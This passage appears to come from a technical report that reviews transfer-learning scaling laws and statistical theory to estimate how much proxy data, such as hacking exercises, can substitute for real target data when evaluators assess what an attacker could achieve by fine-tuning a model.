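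For thermal conductivity, the improvement stopped at around 10,000 simulated polymers. Yoshida and colleagues suggested that in such cases a laboratory could stop simulating and use its computers for something else. But they had only 39 experimental measurements of thermal conductivity, and they noted that no number of simulations could overcome a limit set by the experimental data.

An estimated gap of zero can also be misleading. *Scaling Law of Sim2Real Transfer Learning in Expanding Computational Materials Databases* (Minami, Hayashi and colleagues, 2024) reports a fitted gap of practically zero for the refractive index of polymers. But the pre-training exponent was only 0.0145, so halving the error would take about 6 × 10^20 times as many simulations, and no one could distinguish that curve from one that levels off at a nonzero error.

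For polymer density, Minami and colleagues varied both kinds of data and fitted the full law, with an added constant for irreducible error. They then calculated how many simulated polymers would lower the error as much as one more laboratory measurement. With 71,068 simulations and 601 measurements, the answer was 221, which corresponds to an exchange rate τ of about 0.0045. Their formula gives very different rates for other amounts of simulated data:

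| Simulated polymers | Simulations worth one more measurement |
|---|---|
| 7,107 | about 17 |
| 71,068 | 221 |
| 710,680 | about 3,200 |

The number rises quickly because each new simulation helps less as the error approaches the gap, while a new measurement lowers the gap. The table shows only the value of one more example. The average value per simulation would be higher.

The law failed in one of the other tests, where a network trained on simulations and measurements together instead of one after the other. There, each kind of data became more useful as the other increased, whereas the formula implies that each becomes less useful. An attacker could also train on a mixture.

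Wei, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Analysis of Sim-and-Real Cotraining of Diffusion Policies for Planar Pushing*, trained a robot arm on a mix of human and simulated demonstrations to push an object into position. With 10 human demonstrations alone, the robot succeeded in 2 of 20 trials, and adding simulated demonstrations raised this to 14. With 50 human demonstrations, adding simulated ones raised it from 10 to 19. In larger tests, which used a second simulator as the target environment in place of the real world, the success rate leveled off as simulated demonstrations were added, and only more demonstrations from the target environment raised the ceiling. Loss on real-world data still kept falling as a power law, so a plateau in a test score does not always mean a plateau in loss.

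Model size may also cause a plateau. *Scaling an Autoregressive Transformer for Single-Cell Generation* (2026) reports that loss stopped falling when data grew and model size stayed the same, but kept falling when both grew. A transfer gap measured on a small model may therefore be too high for a larger one, as it was for Mikami and colleagues' image networks.

### One language model and five datasets

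Matthew Barnett of the research organization Epoch AI applied the law to language models in *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer*, using a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters. Pythia's developers saved copies of their models, called checkpoints, at many stages of pre-training on the Pile, a large collection of text. Barnett took 15 checkpoints, the earliest after 537 million tokens and the last after about 300 billion, and fine-tuned each on ten amounts of text from 10 to 1,100 tokens. He did this for five datasets, making 750 runs, which together used less than a millionth of the compute that Meta used to train Llama 3 70B.

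The fitted law was

L(p, f) = (A × p^(−α) + G) × f^(−β) + E

where p is the number of pre-training steps, f the number of fine-tuning tokens and E the irreducible loss. As before, α is the pre-training exponent and β the fine-tuning exponent. Barnett calls G the transfer gap, but the loss that source data cannot remove, apart from E, is G × f^(−β), which equals G only when f is 1. The last column shows what is left of it after fine-tuning on 1,100 tokens:

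| Dataset | G | Fine-tuning exponent | E | Gap at 1,100 tokens (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fictional encyclopedia | 2.570 | 0.123 | 0.538 | 1.09 |
| Statistics textbook | 1.305 | 0.126 | 1.367 | 0.54 |
| Enron emails | 0.595 | 0.159 | 1.373 | 0.20 |
| House cat genome | 0.548 | 0.228 | 2.677 | 0.11 |
| Mathematics papers | 0.166 | 0.059 | 1.758 | 0.11 |

The encyclopedia has by far the largest gap. A language model wrote its biographies about an invented world, and its facts appear nowhere in the Pile. By the last checkpoint, the gap made up 98% of the loss that training could still remove, so further pre-training would have barely reduced the loss. The mathematics papers were also newer than the Pile, but they resemble the older papers in it and have the smallest gap.

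The pre-training exponent ranged from 0.61 to 0.76, varying much less than the fine-tuning exponent. Barnett took this to suggest that pre-training lowers loss at a fairly steady rate whatever the gap, but all five values come from one model and one pre-training collection. *Domain-Aware Scaling Laws Uncover Data Synergy* (2026) compares models with different pre-training mixtures on a programming benchmark. A single data exponent of 0.28 explained only 17% of the variation in loss, and removing code or mathematics from the mixture lowered the exponent. An evaluator therefore shouldn't assume that a rate measured with one kind of proxy data holds for another.

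### Why the cat genome has a small gap

Barnett expected a large gap for the cat genome because DNA has little in common with English. The estimate was only 0.548, slightly below the estimate for the Enron emails, which the Pile contains. The high irreducible loss of 2.677 nats probably explains this. Most of the genome is close to random to the model, so neither pre-training nor fine-tuning can improve its predictions much. Barnett compares this to a file of random digits, on which a model does as well as possible once it has learned that the digits are random.

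A small gap can therefore mean that the domains are close or that the target has little for the model to learn. Comparing the gap with the amount of loss that was removable helps separate the two. Barnett's constants allow this calculation for the earliest checkpoint, taken after 256 steps. The share of the loss above E at that point that no further pre-training could remove is 3% for the mathematics papers, 9% for the emails, 19% for the textbook, 34% for the encyclopedia and 40% for the genome. The genome is the most distant dataset by this measure, as expected, though its figure is rough because its results were the most erratic.

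An evaluator who has a target test but no target training data could keep adding source data until the loss on the target levels off. With the same constants and no fine-tuning, Barnett's formula puts this plateau at G + E, which is 3.11 nats for the encyclopedia and 3.23 for the genome. These plateaus are almost equal, yet target data could eventually remove 2.57 nats from the encyclopedia's loss and only 0.55 from the genome's. The evaluator could measure the sum of G and E but could not tell how much of it an attacker's data would remove, or how fast.

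### Converting the gap law into equivalent data

The law also implies an exchange between pre-training and fine-tuning data. Suppose a pre-trained model has learned from f1 target tokens, and an untrained model needs f2 tokens to reach the same loss. Barnett sets the two losses equal, with p = 1 standing for no pre-training:

(A × p^(−α) + G) × f1^(−β) + E = (A + G) × f2^(−β) + E

The irreducible loss cancels. Dividing and taking both sides to the power 1/β gives

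f2/f1 = [(A + G)/(A × p^(−α) + G)]^(1/β)

This ratio is the effective data multiplier. Barnett's appendix gives a different solution, which does not follow from the equation before it. It has A + G × p^(−α) in the numerator and A + G in the denominator, which would make f2 smaller than f1 and mean that pre-training hurts. The mistake doesn't affect the fitted constants, because Barnett fitted the law for loss directly.

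The corrected formula gives absurd results when used to compare a checkpoint with an untrained model. The last checkpoint's multiplier would be about 200 million for the cat genome and 4 × 10^16 for the encyclopedia. The cause is the constant A, which was fitted to checkpoints with at least 256 steps. The encyclopedia formula, when extrapolated to no pre-training, gives a loss of 288 nats after one token of fine-tuning, whereas a model that guessed evenly among 50,000 tokens would have a loss of about 10.8.

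Comparisons between two checkpoints stay within the range of the experiments and give more sensible figures. For the encyclopedia, continuing pre-training from 17 billion to 300 billion tokens helped as much as multiplying the fine-tuning data by 2.8. Unlimited further pre-training would help only as much as adding 17% more fine-tuning data. For the mathematics papers, it would help as much as multiplying the fine-tuning data by about 40, and possibly by far more, since the confidence interval for the transfer gap extends to zero.

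### Does the multiplier fall?

The formula for f2/f1 does not include the amount of fine-tuning data, so if pre-training makes 10 target tokens worth 1,000, it also makes a million worth 100 million. In Hernandez and colleagues' law for English and Python, by contrast, the multiplier falls by a factor of about 6.6 when the amount of fine-tuning data increases tenfold.

The two laws can give very different estimates of what an attacker could do. Suppose experiments with 1,000 target examples show a multiplier of 1,000, and an attacker has 100,000 target examples. If the multiplier stays constant, the attacker's fine-tuned model would match one trained from scratch on 100 million examples. If the multiplier falls as it did for Python, the figure would be about 2.4 million.

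The disagreement is about the slopes of two learning curves. In Mikami and colleagues' formula, models with and without pre-training have the same fine-tuning exponent, so on log-log axes their curves are parallel once the irreducible loss is subtracted, and the horizontal distance between them is constant. If loss from scratch falls as D^(−b), substituting Hernandez and colleagues' D_T for D makes the fine-tuned model's loss fall as D_F^(−0.18b). Its curve starts much lower but has only 18% of the slope, so the from-scratch curve gradually catches up.

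Both findings could be correct, because the experiments made different comparisons. Hernandez and colleagues compared pre-trained models with models trained from scratch, while Barnett compared more pre-training with less and included no model without pre-training. Mikami and colleagues started from several requirements, one of which was that a model without pre-training has a parallel slope. Barnett's experiments did not test this. A constant multiplier also can't account for ossification, in which the from-scratch model eventually overtakes the pre-trained one.

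Other formulas lead to different conclusions about how the benefit of pre-training changes as target data grows. *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data for Language Models* (2025) describes a "rectified" law that treats pre-training as an amount of data the model has already learned. If this amount is fixed, it matters less as fine-tuning data grows, and the multiplier falls. *Provable Target Sample Complexity Improvements as Pre-Trained Models Scale* (Fukuchi, Hataya and Matsui, 2026) derives an error bound that falls faster with target data when there is more source data. The bound assumes that a better pre-trained model needs a simpler added component to adapt it to the target. If actual errors followed this bound, the advantage of more pre-training would grow with the amount of target data.

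An experimenter with enough target data could decide between these possibilities for a given pair of domains by fine-tuning on several amounts of it and comparing the slopes. For an evaluator who has to borrow a slope from another pair, assuming a constant multiplier is more cautious than assuming a falling one if the attacker may have more target data than the borrowed experiment used. The constant multiplier gives a higher estimate of the attacker's effective data.

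## What statistical theory says a related example is worth

Experiments have not settled whether each related example stays as valuable as a dataset grows. Statisticians have approached the question by specifying exactly how a source differs from a target, then proving how many target examples a source dataset can replace.

### The transfer exponent

Hanneke and Kpotufe (2020), in *On the Value of Target Data in Transfer Learning*, consider a learner that chooses from a fixed set of classifiers, which are rules that give each input one of two labels. Source examples come from a distribution P and target examples from a distribution Q. A classifier's excess error is its error rate minus the lowest error rate that any classifier in the set achieves on the same distribution. Write E_P(h) and E_Q(h) for the excess errors of a classifier h on the source and the target. A number ρ is a transfer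 exponent from P to Q if, for some constant C, every classifier in the set satisfies

E_Q(h) ≤ C × E_P(h)^(1/ρ)

The smallest such ρ is the most informative. If ρ is 2 and C is 1, a classifier within 1 percentage point of the best on the source could be as much as 10 points from the best on the target.

The exponent converts directly into an amount of data. When the labels contain no noise, a good learner's excess error falls roughly as 1/n with n examples. Training on n source examples therefore brings E_P down to about 1/n and E_Q down to about 1/n^(1/ρ). A learner with n^(1/ρ) target examples would do equally well, so Hanneke and Kpotufe, in *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for MultiTask Learning* (2020), call n^(1/ρ) the effective data size that the source contributes. With ρ = 2 and constants ignored, the conversion is:

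| Source examples | Equivalent target examples | Average exchange rate τ |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.01 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.001 |
| 100,000,000 | 10,000 | 0.0001 |

The exchange rate is constant only if ρ is 1. *The Power and Limitation of Pretraining-Finetuning for Linear Regression under Covariate Shift* (Wu, Zou and colleagues, 2022) finds the same square relation for a large class of linear regression problems, where about N² source examples are as good as N target examples.

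For the attacker with 10,000 records of real software flaws, the evaluator would need to know the gain from 10,000^ρ exercises. That is 1 million if ρ is 1.5, 100 million if it is 2, and 10 billion if it is 2.5. An error of 0.5 in ρ therefore changes how far the evaluator must extrapolate by a factor of 100.

Together, n_P source examples and n_Q target examples have an effective size of about n_P^(1/ρ) + n_Q. Hanneke and Kpotufe proved that one method reaches the corresponding error and that no method can do much better on every pair of distributions with the same ρ. Statisticians call this a minimax result because it describes the smallest worst-case error a learner can guarantee. The sum is at most twice its larger term, so a learner that ignored the less informative dataset would lose only a constant factor.

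### A threshold on a line

An example shows where the exponent comes from. Suppose every input is a number between −1 and 1, and the correct label is "yes" above 0 and "no" below it. The learner assumes a single cutoff and must estimate its location. If it puts the cutoff at 0.1, it mislabels every input between 0 and 0.1.

Target inputs are spread evenly, so this interval contains 10% of those above 0. Source inputs above 0 have a density proportional to their distance from 0, so the interval contains only 1% of them. In general, a cutoff at t gives an error proportional to t on the target and t² on the source, so the exponent ρ is 2 here, though other densities give other exponents.

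The shortage of source inputs near the cutoff also slows learning. Out of 10,000 source inputs above 0, the closest to the cutoff is typically about 0.01 away. About 100 evenly spread target inputs are enough to get one that close.

Transfer in the opposite direction, from Q to P, is easier. Below 0, both distributions are uniform, so target data is as useful as source data for learning about the source. Above 0, target data is more useful than source data because more of its inputs are close to the cutoff. The exponent from Q to P is therefore 1, compared with 2 from P to Q.

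Symmetric measures of distance miss this asymmetry and can also make transfer look harder than it is. Suppose the source is uniform between 0 and 2, the target is uniform between 0 and 1, and the true cutoff is at 0.5. Then ρ is 1, and a source example is worth about half a target example, because half the source inputs fall where the target has none. Some older measures, however, compare a classifier's error on the two distributions and take the largest difference, which is 25 percentage points here. The resulting bounds suggest that source data cannot bring the target error below about 25%. The exponent ρ can be 1 even when the two sets of inputs do not overlap, if the same rule separates the labels in both. An evaluator therefore can't infer a low exchange rate just because exercises and real cases look different.

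### When source data is better than target data

If source inputs are concentrated near the cutoff instead, ρ is less than 1. Hanneke and Kpotufe call this super-transfer. With ρ = 0.5, a thousand source examples are worth a million target examples.

Cleaner labels can have the same effect. Hanneke and Kpotufe give the example of controlled laboratory data as the source and noisy real-world data as the target. Suppose excess error falls as n^(−r_P) on the source and n^(−r_Q) on the target, where each rate lies between 1/2 for the noisiest labels and 1 for clean ones. The effective size of n source examples is then

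n^(r_P/(r_Q × ρ))

When ρ = 1, n source examples are worth n² target examples if the source labels are clean and the target labels are very noisy, and √n if the source labels are noisy and the target labels are clean. So even when ρ = 1, a thousand source examples could be worth anything from about 30 target examples to a million, depending on the noise.

Proxy data can improve a model more than the same amount of target data would, an effect called super-transfer. An evaluator therefore can't always treat a result from proxy data as a lower bound on what target data would achieve. For example, a set of exercises with confirmed solutions might teach a model more per example than an archive of real intrusions, in which many records are incomplete or wrong.

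The lower bound is safer if the attacker can use both kinds of data. Proxy data is often public, and an attacker with the same model, skill and computing power could repeat the evaluator's training and discard any private data that didn't help. The evaluator's result on a target test is then a lower bound on the attacker's best result, whatever the value of ρ. The argument does not apply to a result on a proxy test, and the bound does not show how much better the attacker could do.

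### Labels of different quality

Cai and Wei (2019), in *Transfer Learning for Nonparametric Classification*, assume only that the probability of each label changes smoothly with the input, rather than restricting the learner to a small set of classifiers. The source and target have similar inputs, but their labels differ in reliability, as when many online workers label the source and a few experts label the target.

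The relative signal exponent, γ, measures this difference in reliability. At every input, the more probable label must be the same in both datasets. If its probability is 1/2 + m in the target, it must be at least 1/2 + C × m^γ in the source, where C is again a constant. If C = 1 and γ = 2, the workers must be right at least 66% of the time on questions that experts answer correctly 90% of the time. On questions that experts answer correctly 60% of the time, the workers may be right only 51% of the time, so their labels may be least reliable on the hardest questions.

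Cai and Wei proved that n source examples have an effective sample size of

n^((2β + d)/(2γβ + d))

where d is the number of input features and β measures smoothness, with a maximum of 1 in their main results. With two features, β = 1 and γ = 2, a million source examples count as 10,000 target examples. With 100 features, the same formula gives about 770,000. Examples are so far apart in many dimensions that learning is slow with either kind of label, and their reliability makes less difference. If γ is less than 1, a source example is again worth more than a target example. Cai and Wei's simulations used γ = 0.3 with two features, for which 1,000 source examples count as about 41,000.

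The method classifies an input by a weighted vote of its nearest neighbors in both datasets. Another version needs no prior knowledge of γ or the smoothness and loses only a logarithmic factor.

### A constant ratio for close tasks and a floor for distant ones

These results assume that the same classifier is best for both source and target. *Minimax Lower Bounds for Transfer Learning* (Mousavi Kalan, Fabian and colleagues, 2020) allows the best solutions to differ. It studies regression, in which a model predicts numbers, using linear models and neural networks with one hidden layer. Its transfer distance, Δ, is the difference between the true source and target weights, adjusted for how much each input feature varies in the target.

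They derived a lower bound on the error of any learning method, which behaves differently depending on Δ:

- When Δ is small, the main part of the bound falls in proportion to 1/(r_S × n_S + r_T × n_T), where n_S and n_T are the numbers of source and target examples. The coefficients r_S and r_T depend on the inputs and the model. Each source example is roughly equivalent to r_S/r_T target examples, so the exchange rate is constant.
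- When Δ is moderate or large, the bound does not depend on the number of source examples. Even unlimited source data leaves an error that only target data can reduce.

This floor is a theoretical counterpart of the transfer gap. In the simulations, source inputs had twice the variance of target inputs, so r_S/r_T was 2. With 50 target examples, adding source examples kept lowering the error when the source and target tasks were close, but the error leveled off when they were distant.

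The boundary between the two cases depends on the amount of data. Two tasks count as close if Δ is below a limit proportional to 1/√(r_S × n_S + r_T × n_T), so four times as much data halves the limit. Any fixed nonzero difference between the tasks will exceed the limit once there is enough data. An evaluator could therefore find a constant exchange rate in small experiments that no longer holds in larger ones, even though the domains had not changed.

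Mousavi Kalan and colleagues also calculated the distance for real photographs, with cat breeds as the source. The distance was 11.6 to dog breeds, 12.4 to big cats, 13.5 to butterflies and 16.4 to airplanes. Among the three targets with similar noise, the error of a network trained only on cat breeds rose with distance, from big cats to butterflies to airplanes. To calculate these distances, however, the researchers trained a model on each target's full training set, which an evaluator without target data cannot do.

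### A little target data combined with a lot of source data

Adding effective sizes can understate what someone with both kinds of data could achieve. Zhou and Yang (2025), in *On a synergistic learning phenomenon in nonparametric domain adaptation*, study a learner that estimates a curve from noisy points. Target inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Source inputs are rare near 0, with density a × x^(a−1), where a larger a makes them rarer. For a = 5 and a curve with limited slope, the squared error with n source examples and m target examples is proportional to

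(m/n)^(1/4) × m^(−2/3)

provided that m lies between about n^(3/7) and n. A million source examples alone are worth about 7,200 target examples, if constants are ignored. Adding 10,000 target examples gives a total effective size of about 56,000, whereas simple addition would give 17,200. The few target examples fill in the region near 0, and the source covers the rest of the curve more densely than the target data could.

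Hanneke and Kpotufe later reached a similar conclusion about their own theory. In *Help Me Help You* (2024), they distinguish a weak regime, in which the best guaranteed rate is that of the better dataset alone, from a strong regime, in which both datasets together do much better. The transfer exponent describes only the weak regime. As an example of the strong regime, a model trained on source photographs may recognize objects equally well by their shape or by the color of the background, but only shape works in the target. A small amount of target data rules out the background-based solutions, and the large source dataset then refines the shape-based ones.

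An attacker could benefit in the same way from a small private archive and a large public collection of exercises. The evaluator cannot test this combination without the archive. Hanneke and Kpotufe proved that problems with a convex loss and a convex set of models, such as ordinary linear regression, always fall in the weak regime. Training a neural network is not a convex problem, so the proof does not cover large models.

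### When pre-training improves the rate

A second dataset can lower error at every data size or make error fall faster as data grows. Shabanzadeh, Wu and Mondelli (2026), in *Minimax-optimal Scaling Laws in Ridge Regression via Transfer Learning*, identify when pre-training followed by fine-tuning makes error fall faster. They pre-train a model on source data using ridge regression (linear regression with a penalty on large weights), then fine-tune it on target data with a penalty for moving away from the pre-trained weights.

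Source and target share the same true weights but differ in how much their features vary. The variance of the k-th feature is proportional to k^(−a) in the source and k^(−b) in the target. The target has n examples and the source has n^g. Using both datasets gives a better rate than using either alone only if b − a is greater than 1 and g lies between a critical value and 1. *When do data mixtures improve scaling laws?* (2026) derived this condition for a learner that has both datasets. Shabanzadeh and colleagues later showed that fine-tuning can reach the same rate for someone who has downloaded the pre-trained model's weights but doesn't have the source data.

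In one of their simulated settings, a is 2 and b is 6, so the less prominent features vary much more in the source and their weights are easier to learn there. The critical value of g is 0.51. For g = 0.75, the formulas give an error that falls as n^(−0.88) with target data alone, n^(−0.75) with source data alone and n^(−0.94) with both. At 10,000 target examples, adding 1,000 source examples is worth about 8,700 more target examples, again ignoring constants. The effective data multiplier is 1.9, rising to 2.5 at a million target examples.

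In this setting, the multiplier can therefore grow with the amount of target data, unlike in either fitted law from the previous section. But the source dataset must grow too, while remaining smaller than the target dataset. Once g reaches 1, source data alone achieves the best rate, and target data no longer improves it. Evaluators usually expect the opposite case, in which proxy data is plentiful but worth less per example.

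The ridge result is consistent with the theorem about the weak regime, even though linear regression is convex. Hanneke and Kpotufe's measures use only the relation between source and target errors, while the ridge result also uses how well each dataset covers each feature.

Shabanzadeh and colleagues also pre-trained GPT-2 small, an early language model, on educational web text and fine-tuned it on Python. With a fixed amount of web text, the fine-tuned model did better than a model trained only on Python when Python data was scarce, but the Python-only model gradually caught up as Python data increased. When the web text grew along with the Python data, the fine-tuned model's loss could fall faster than with either dataset alone, at least at the smaller sizes. This advantage shrank when the models made several passes over the Python data. The experiment supports the view that the multiplier's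 trend depends partly on whether the source dataset also grows.

### What the proofs assume

The assumption of a shared best classifier is doubtful for many proxies. Every hacking exercise contains a flaw, so a model that always reports one is never wrong on exercises, but it would be wrong about most real code. Hanneke and Kpotufe also analyze the case where the best source and target classifiers differ. With source data alone, their bound on the target's excess error levels off at the excess error of the best source classifier, however many source examples the learner has.

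The basic bounds are uninformative for large networks. They depend on d_H/n, where d_H is the VC dimension of the fixed set of classifiers, the largest number of inputs that those classifiers can label in every possible way. For a network with billions of weights, d_H is so large that with 10,000 examples the bound allows any error rate. The theory also assumes that the learner starts with no information beyond the two datasets, while an attacker starts with a pre-trained model that may already have learned much of what is in either dataset.

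An attacker may do better than the worst-case rates. A minimax lower bound means that every method does badly on some pair of distributions, but the attacker's domain may be easier. The conversion from n to n^(1/ρ) compares guaranteed rates for source and target data. Actual learning could be faster with either, so the estimate could be too high or too low.

Knowing which proxy data is relevant can matter as much as having a lot of it. Hanneke and Kpotufe proved that with many small source datasets and noisy labels, no method can guarantee the best rate without further information, even if all the sources share the same best classifier. Ranking the sources by closeness to the target is enough to nearly reach that rate. A specialist attacker might have the knowledge to supply such a ranking when an evaluator could not.

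The theory doesn't give the value of ρ for a real pair of domains. Hanneke and Kpotufe's methods don't require it, which helps someone who wants a good classifier but not an evaluator who needs the number. One of their methods suggests a way around this problem when the evaluator has unlabeled target inputs. It takes all the classifiers that fit the source data almost as well as the best one and measures how much they disagree on the target inputs. If they hardly disagree, the source-trained classifier must already be close to the best in the set, and labeled target data could improve it very little. The argument still requires the source and target to share a best classifier, and nobody can search all the near-optimal settings of a large network's weights.

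## Measured exchange rates between related domains

Theory doesn't give the exchange rate τ for a real pair of domains, so experimenters have to measure it by training models. Recent studies have done this for medical scans, heart recordings, text and images. Many of their formulas fit the results closely, but most of the constants come from training on the target domain.

### A constant rate for each pair of scan types

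*Knowledge Transfer Scaling Laws for 3D Medical Imaging* (Lee, Du et al., 2026) makes the simplest assumption, that τ is constant for each ordered pair of domains. The study covered six types of scan: CT of the abdomen, CT of the head and neck, MRI of the abdomen, two kinds of brain MRI (T1 and T2), and PET of the head and neck. The models learned to reconstruct hidden parts of a scan, and the loss measured the reconstruction error.

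After training on T scans from target domain i, a model's loss on that domain is

L = E_i + C_i/T^β_i

After training on T scans from domain j instead, its loss on domain i is

L = E_i + C_i/(τ_ij × T)^β_i

Each scan from j therefore counts as τ_ij scans from i. For a mixture, Lee and colleagues add up the contributions of all the domains. Their breakdown of a budget of 100,000 scans implies these rates:

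| Trained on | Abdominal CT | Abdominal MRI | Brain T1 | Brain T2 | Head CT | Head PET |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abdominal CT | 1 | 0.47 | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| Abdominal MRI | 0.56 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.14 | 0.03 |
| Brain T1 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 1 | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.06 |
| Brain T2 | 0.49 | 0.32 | 0.26 | 1 | 0.19 | 0.03 |
| Head CT | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.39 | 0.19 | 1 | 0.28 |
| Head PET | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.28 | 1 |

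The apparent similarity of two domains predicts their exchange rate poorly. A T2 brain scan is worth more for learning about abdominal CT (0.49) than about T1 brain scans (0.26).

Nine of the 15 pairs in the table have the same rate in both directions to two decimal places, and the largest difference is a factor of 1.4, which hardly supports Lee and colleagues' description of transfer as strongly asymmetric. One of their figures also gives 0.56 from abdominal CT to abdominal MRI and 0.42 in reverse, but in the budget breakdown, transfer from MRI to CT is stronger.

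The measured rates were useful for choosing training data. With 50,000 scans, the mixture chosen using the rates gave an average loss of 0.045, compared with 0.080 for a mixture chosen from the same learning curves with all transfer set to zero. Lee and colleagues also fitted the law to budgets of 10,000 to 100,000 scans and predicted an average loss of 0.0227 at 200,000. The measured loss was 0.0224. Doubling the budget from 100,000 lowered the loss by only 15%, so this error in loss corresponds to an error of roughly 6% in the amount of data. But this comparison covers all 30 rates together, so errors in individual rates could have canceled out.

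The two formulas share the floor E_i, so they imply that enough abdominal CT scans would make a model as good at PET as unlimited PET scans would. Under these formulas, there is no transfer gap. If a gap does exist, τ must fall as source data accumulates, and a rate measured in small experiments will be too high for large ones. Lee and colleagues note that transfer could change at larger scales and suggest making τ depend on the budget.

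An evaluator with a target test but no target training data could not obtain τ this way. Training on proxy data alone would let the evaluator fit E_i, β_i and the combination C_i/τ_ij^β_i, but not C_i and τ_ij separately. The evaluator therefore could not tell from the curve whether the data was a poor proxy for an easily learned target or a good proxy for a difficult one. Lee and colleagues could separate C_i from τ_ij because they had trained on every target.

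### Data a model has already learned

In 2024 Haowei Lin and colleagues proposed the rectified scaling law, which counts pre-training as data already learned, as a way to choose which language model to fine-tune:

L(D) = B/(D_l + D^β) + E

Here D is the amount of fine-tuning data and D_l is the "pre-learned data size", which is closely related to D_T. A model with no pre-learned data but the same B, β and E would need (D_l + D^β)^(1/β) examples to reach the same loss.

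Suppose β is 0.5 and D_l is 1,000. Fine-tuning on 10,000 examples then gives 1.21 million examples of total effective data, a multiplier of 121. Fine-tuning on 1 million examples gives 4 million, a multiplier of 4. The effective data transferred, D_T, grows from 1.2 million to 3 million examples while the multiplier falls, as in Hernandez and colleagues' 2021 law. An experimenter finds D_l by fine-tuning on several amounts of target data, so an evaluator with no target data cannot find it.

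*Data Mixing Optimization for Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* instead measures what other domains contribute during fine-tuning itself. With N tokens in total and N_i from domain i, the loss on that domain is

L_i = C_i × [N_i + k_i × (N − N_i)^α_i]^(−β_i) + E_i

The term with k_i is the effective data transferred from the other domains. The experimenters fitted the formula to Llama 3.2 3B, an open language model, using 660,000 tokens each of general instructions, mathematics and code. For each domain in turn they varied its own data from a third to three times that amount and left the other two unchanged. The fitted constants imply the following:

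| Target | k | α | Effective tokens from 1.32 million tokens of the other two domains | Average τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | 0.195 | 0.529 | 336 | 0.00025 |
| Mathematics | 0.040 | 0.447 | 22 | 0.00002 |
| Code | 0.124 | 0.524 | 198 | 0.00015 |

These contributions are negligible compared with the 660,000 tokens from the target itself. In the experiments, however, more instruction data also improved predictions in mathematics and code, which the fitted constants cannot explain.

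The fits do not really measure k and α separately. Each fit used five runs to find five constants, and the amount of data from other domains was the same in all five runs, so the runs can determine only the whole term k × (N − N_i)^α. For code, α = 0 and k = 198 would fit exactly as well as the values in the table. With a hundred times as much data from other domains, those constants would still give 198 effective tokens, while the table's values would give about 2,200.

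The main test was whether the formula could be used to find a good mixture. Across four models and three data budgets, the mixtures it produced gave perplexities (the exponential of the loss) that averaged 0.66% higher than those of the best of 21 mixtures the experimenters tried directly. The largest gap was 2.1%, for the smallest model with the most data. A formula can produce good mixtures even if its values for k and α are inaccurate, especially when many mixtures perform almost equally well.

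In another experiment, training on a mixture of 68% general instructions and 32% medical questions gave an accuracy of 76.8% on medical questions, compared with 76.4% for the same number of purely medical tokens. If the difference is real, the general tokens were worth at least as much as the medical tokens they replaced. The fitting procedure doesn't allow proxy data to count for more than its actual size, so it would miss any case in which it is better than target data.

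### Effective data transferred in heart recordings

In the 2021 law, D_T grows with model size, with an exponent of 0.38. Li, Bonassi and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Electrocardiogram Models Scale?*, found the opposite for electrocardiograms, which are recordings of the heart's electrical activity. They pre-trained transformers to recognize six abnormalities, using a collection of 2.3 million recordings, then fine-tuned them on six other tasks and fitted the same formula for D_T. The exponent on model size was negative for all six tasks, meaning that pre-training replaced less fine-tuning data for larger models.

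The exponents on fine-tuning data also differed greatly from the 0.18 for English and Python. They were 1.78, 1.85 and 2.59 for three tasks similar to pre-training, and 0.42 for detecting structural heart disease, which was less similar. An exponent above 1 means the multiplier rises as fine-tuning data grows. At 2.59, doubling the fine-tuning data multiplies D_T by six and the ratio D_T/D_F by three. In 2021 a closer pre-training distribution had a smaller exponent, but here the closer tasks had larger ones. An evaluator therefore can't use the exponent to measure how close two domains are.

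These exponents can't hold over a wide range of data. The task with an exponent of 1.78 has only about 5,500 training recordings, so no one can train a from-scratch model on more than that for comparison. At that exponent, a tenfold increase in fine-tuning data would multiply D_T by 60, and D_T would soon exceed the number of recordings available. Li and colleagues estimated the exponents from randomly chosen points on smoothed curves and reported neither the quality of the fit nor an error on held-out data.

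Model size may have had different effects in the two studies because the pre-training tasks differed. Hernandez and colleagues trained models to predict text, a task on which larger models do better by learning more. Li and colleagues' transformers learned only six labels, and their performance on that task stopped improving at around a million parameters, so larger models may have had little more to transfer.

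Li and colleagues also found that the training method had a large effect, even with the same recordings and the same type of network. They froze the pre-trained networks and trained a simple classifier on top of them to detect structural heart disease. Excess loss on this task fell as a power of the amount of pre-training data, with an exponent of 0.004 for transformers that had learned from labels and 0.366 for transformers that had learned to fill in hidden heartbeats. Ten times as much pre-training data would remove about 1% of the excess loss in the first case and 57% in the second. An exchange rate that an evaluator measures with one training method may therefore be far too low for an attacker who uses another.

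Li and colleagues also related the loss on the pre-training task to the loss on each new task:

excess loss on new task = K × (excess loss on pre-training task)^c

Li and colleagues fitted K and c separately for 11 tasks and four combinations of network and training method. The average exponent c was 0.13 for transformers trained on labels and 0.47 for those trained to fill in heartbeats. At these averages, halving the excess loss in pre-training would lower the excess loss on a new task by about 8% and 28%, respectively. Individual exponents ranged from 0.05 to 1.63. Eight of the 44 were exactly 0.050, probably because that was the lowest value the fitting allowed. The largest reported advantage for training without labels, a factor of 7.6, comes from dividing by one of these eight.

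### Laws for whole mixtures

A mixture law can predict loss on the target from the share of each domain in the training data, without estimating effective data at all. In the additive law proposed by Shukor, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures*, the loss is

L = E + 1/(C_1 × h_1^γ_1 + … + C_k × h_k^γ_k) + A/N^α + B/D^β

where h_i is the share of domain i, N is the model size and D is the total number of training tokens. Only the second term depends on the mixture, so a better mixture lowers the loss by the same amount at every scale. Extra tokens help less and less as D grows, and the number of tokens that a better mixture is worth therefore increases. In a second version, the joint law, A and B also depend on the mixture.

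For language, Shukor and colleagues fitted both laws to models of 412 million to 1.4 billion parameters trained on up to 46 billion tokens. They tested the predictions on larger models with new mixtures, four at 3 billion parameters and one at 7 billion, training on up to 150 billion tokens. The average errors in loss were:

| Text | Additive law | Joint law |
|---|---|---|
| C4 (filtered web pages) | 0.31% | 0.34% |
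| StackExchange | 0.36% | 0.47% |
| CommonCrawl (web pages) | 0.58% | 0.90% |
| Books | 0.80% | 1.19% |
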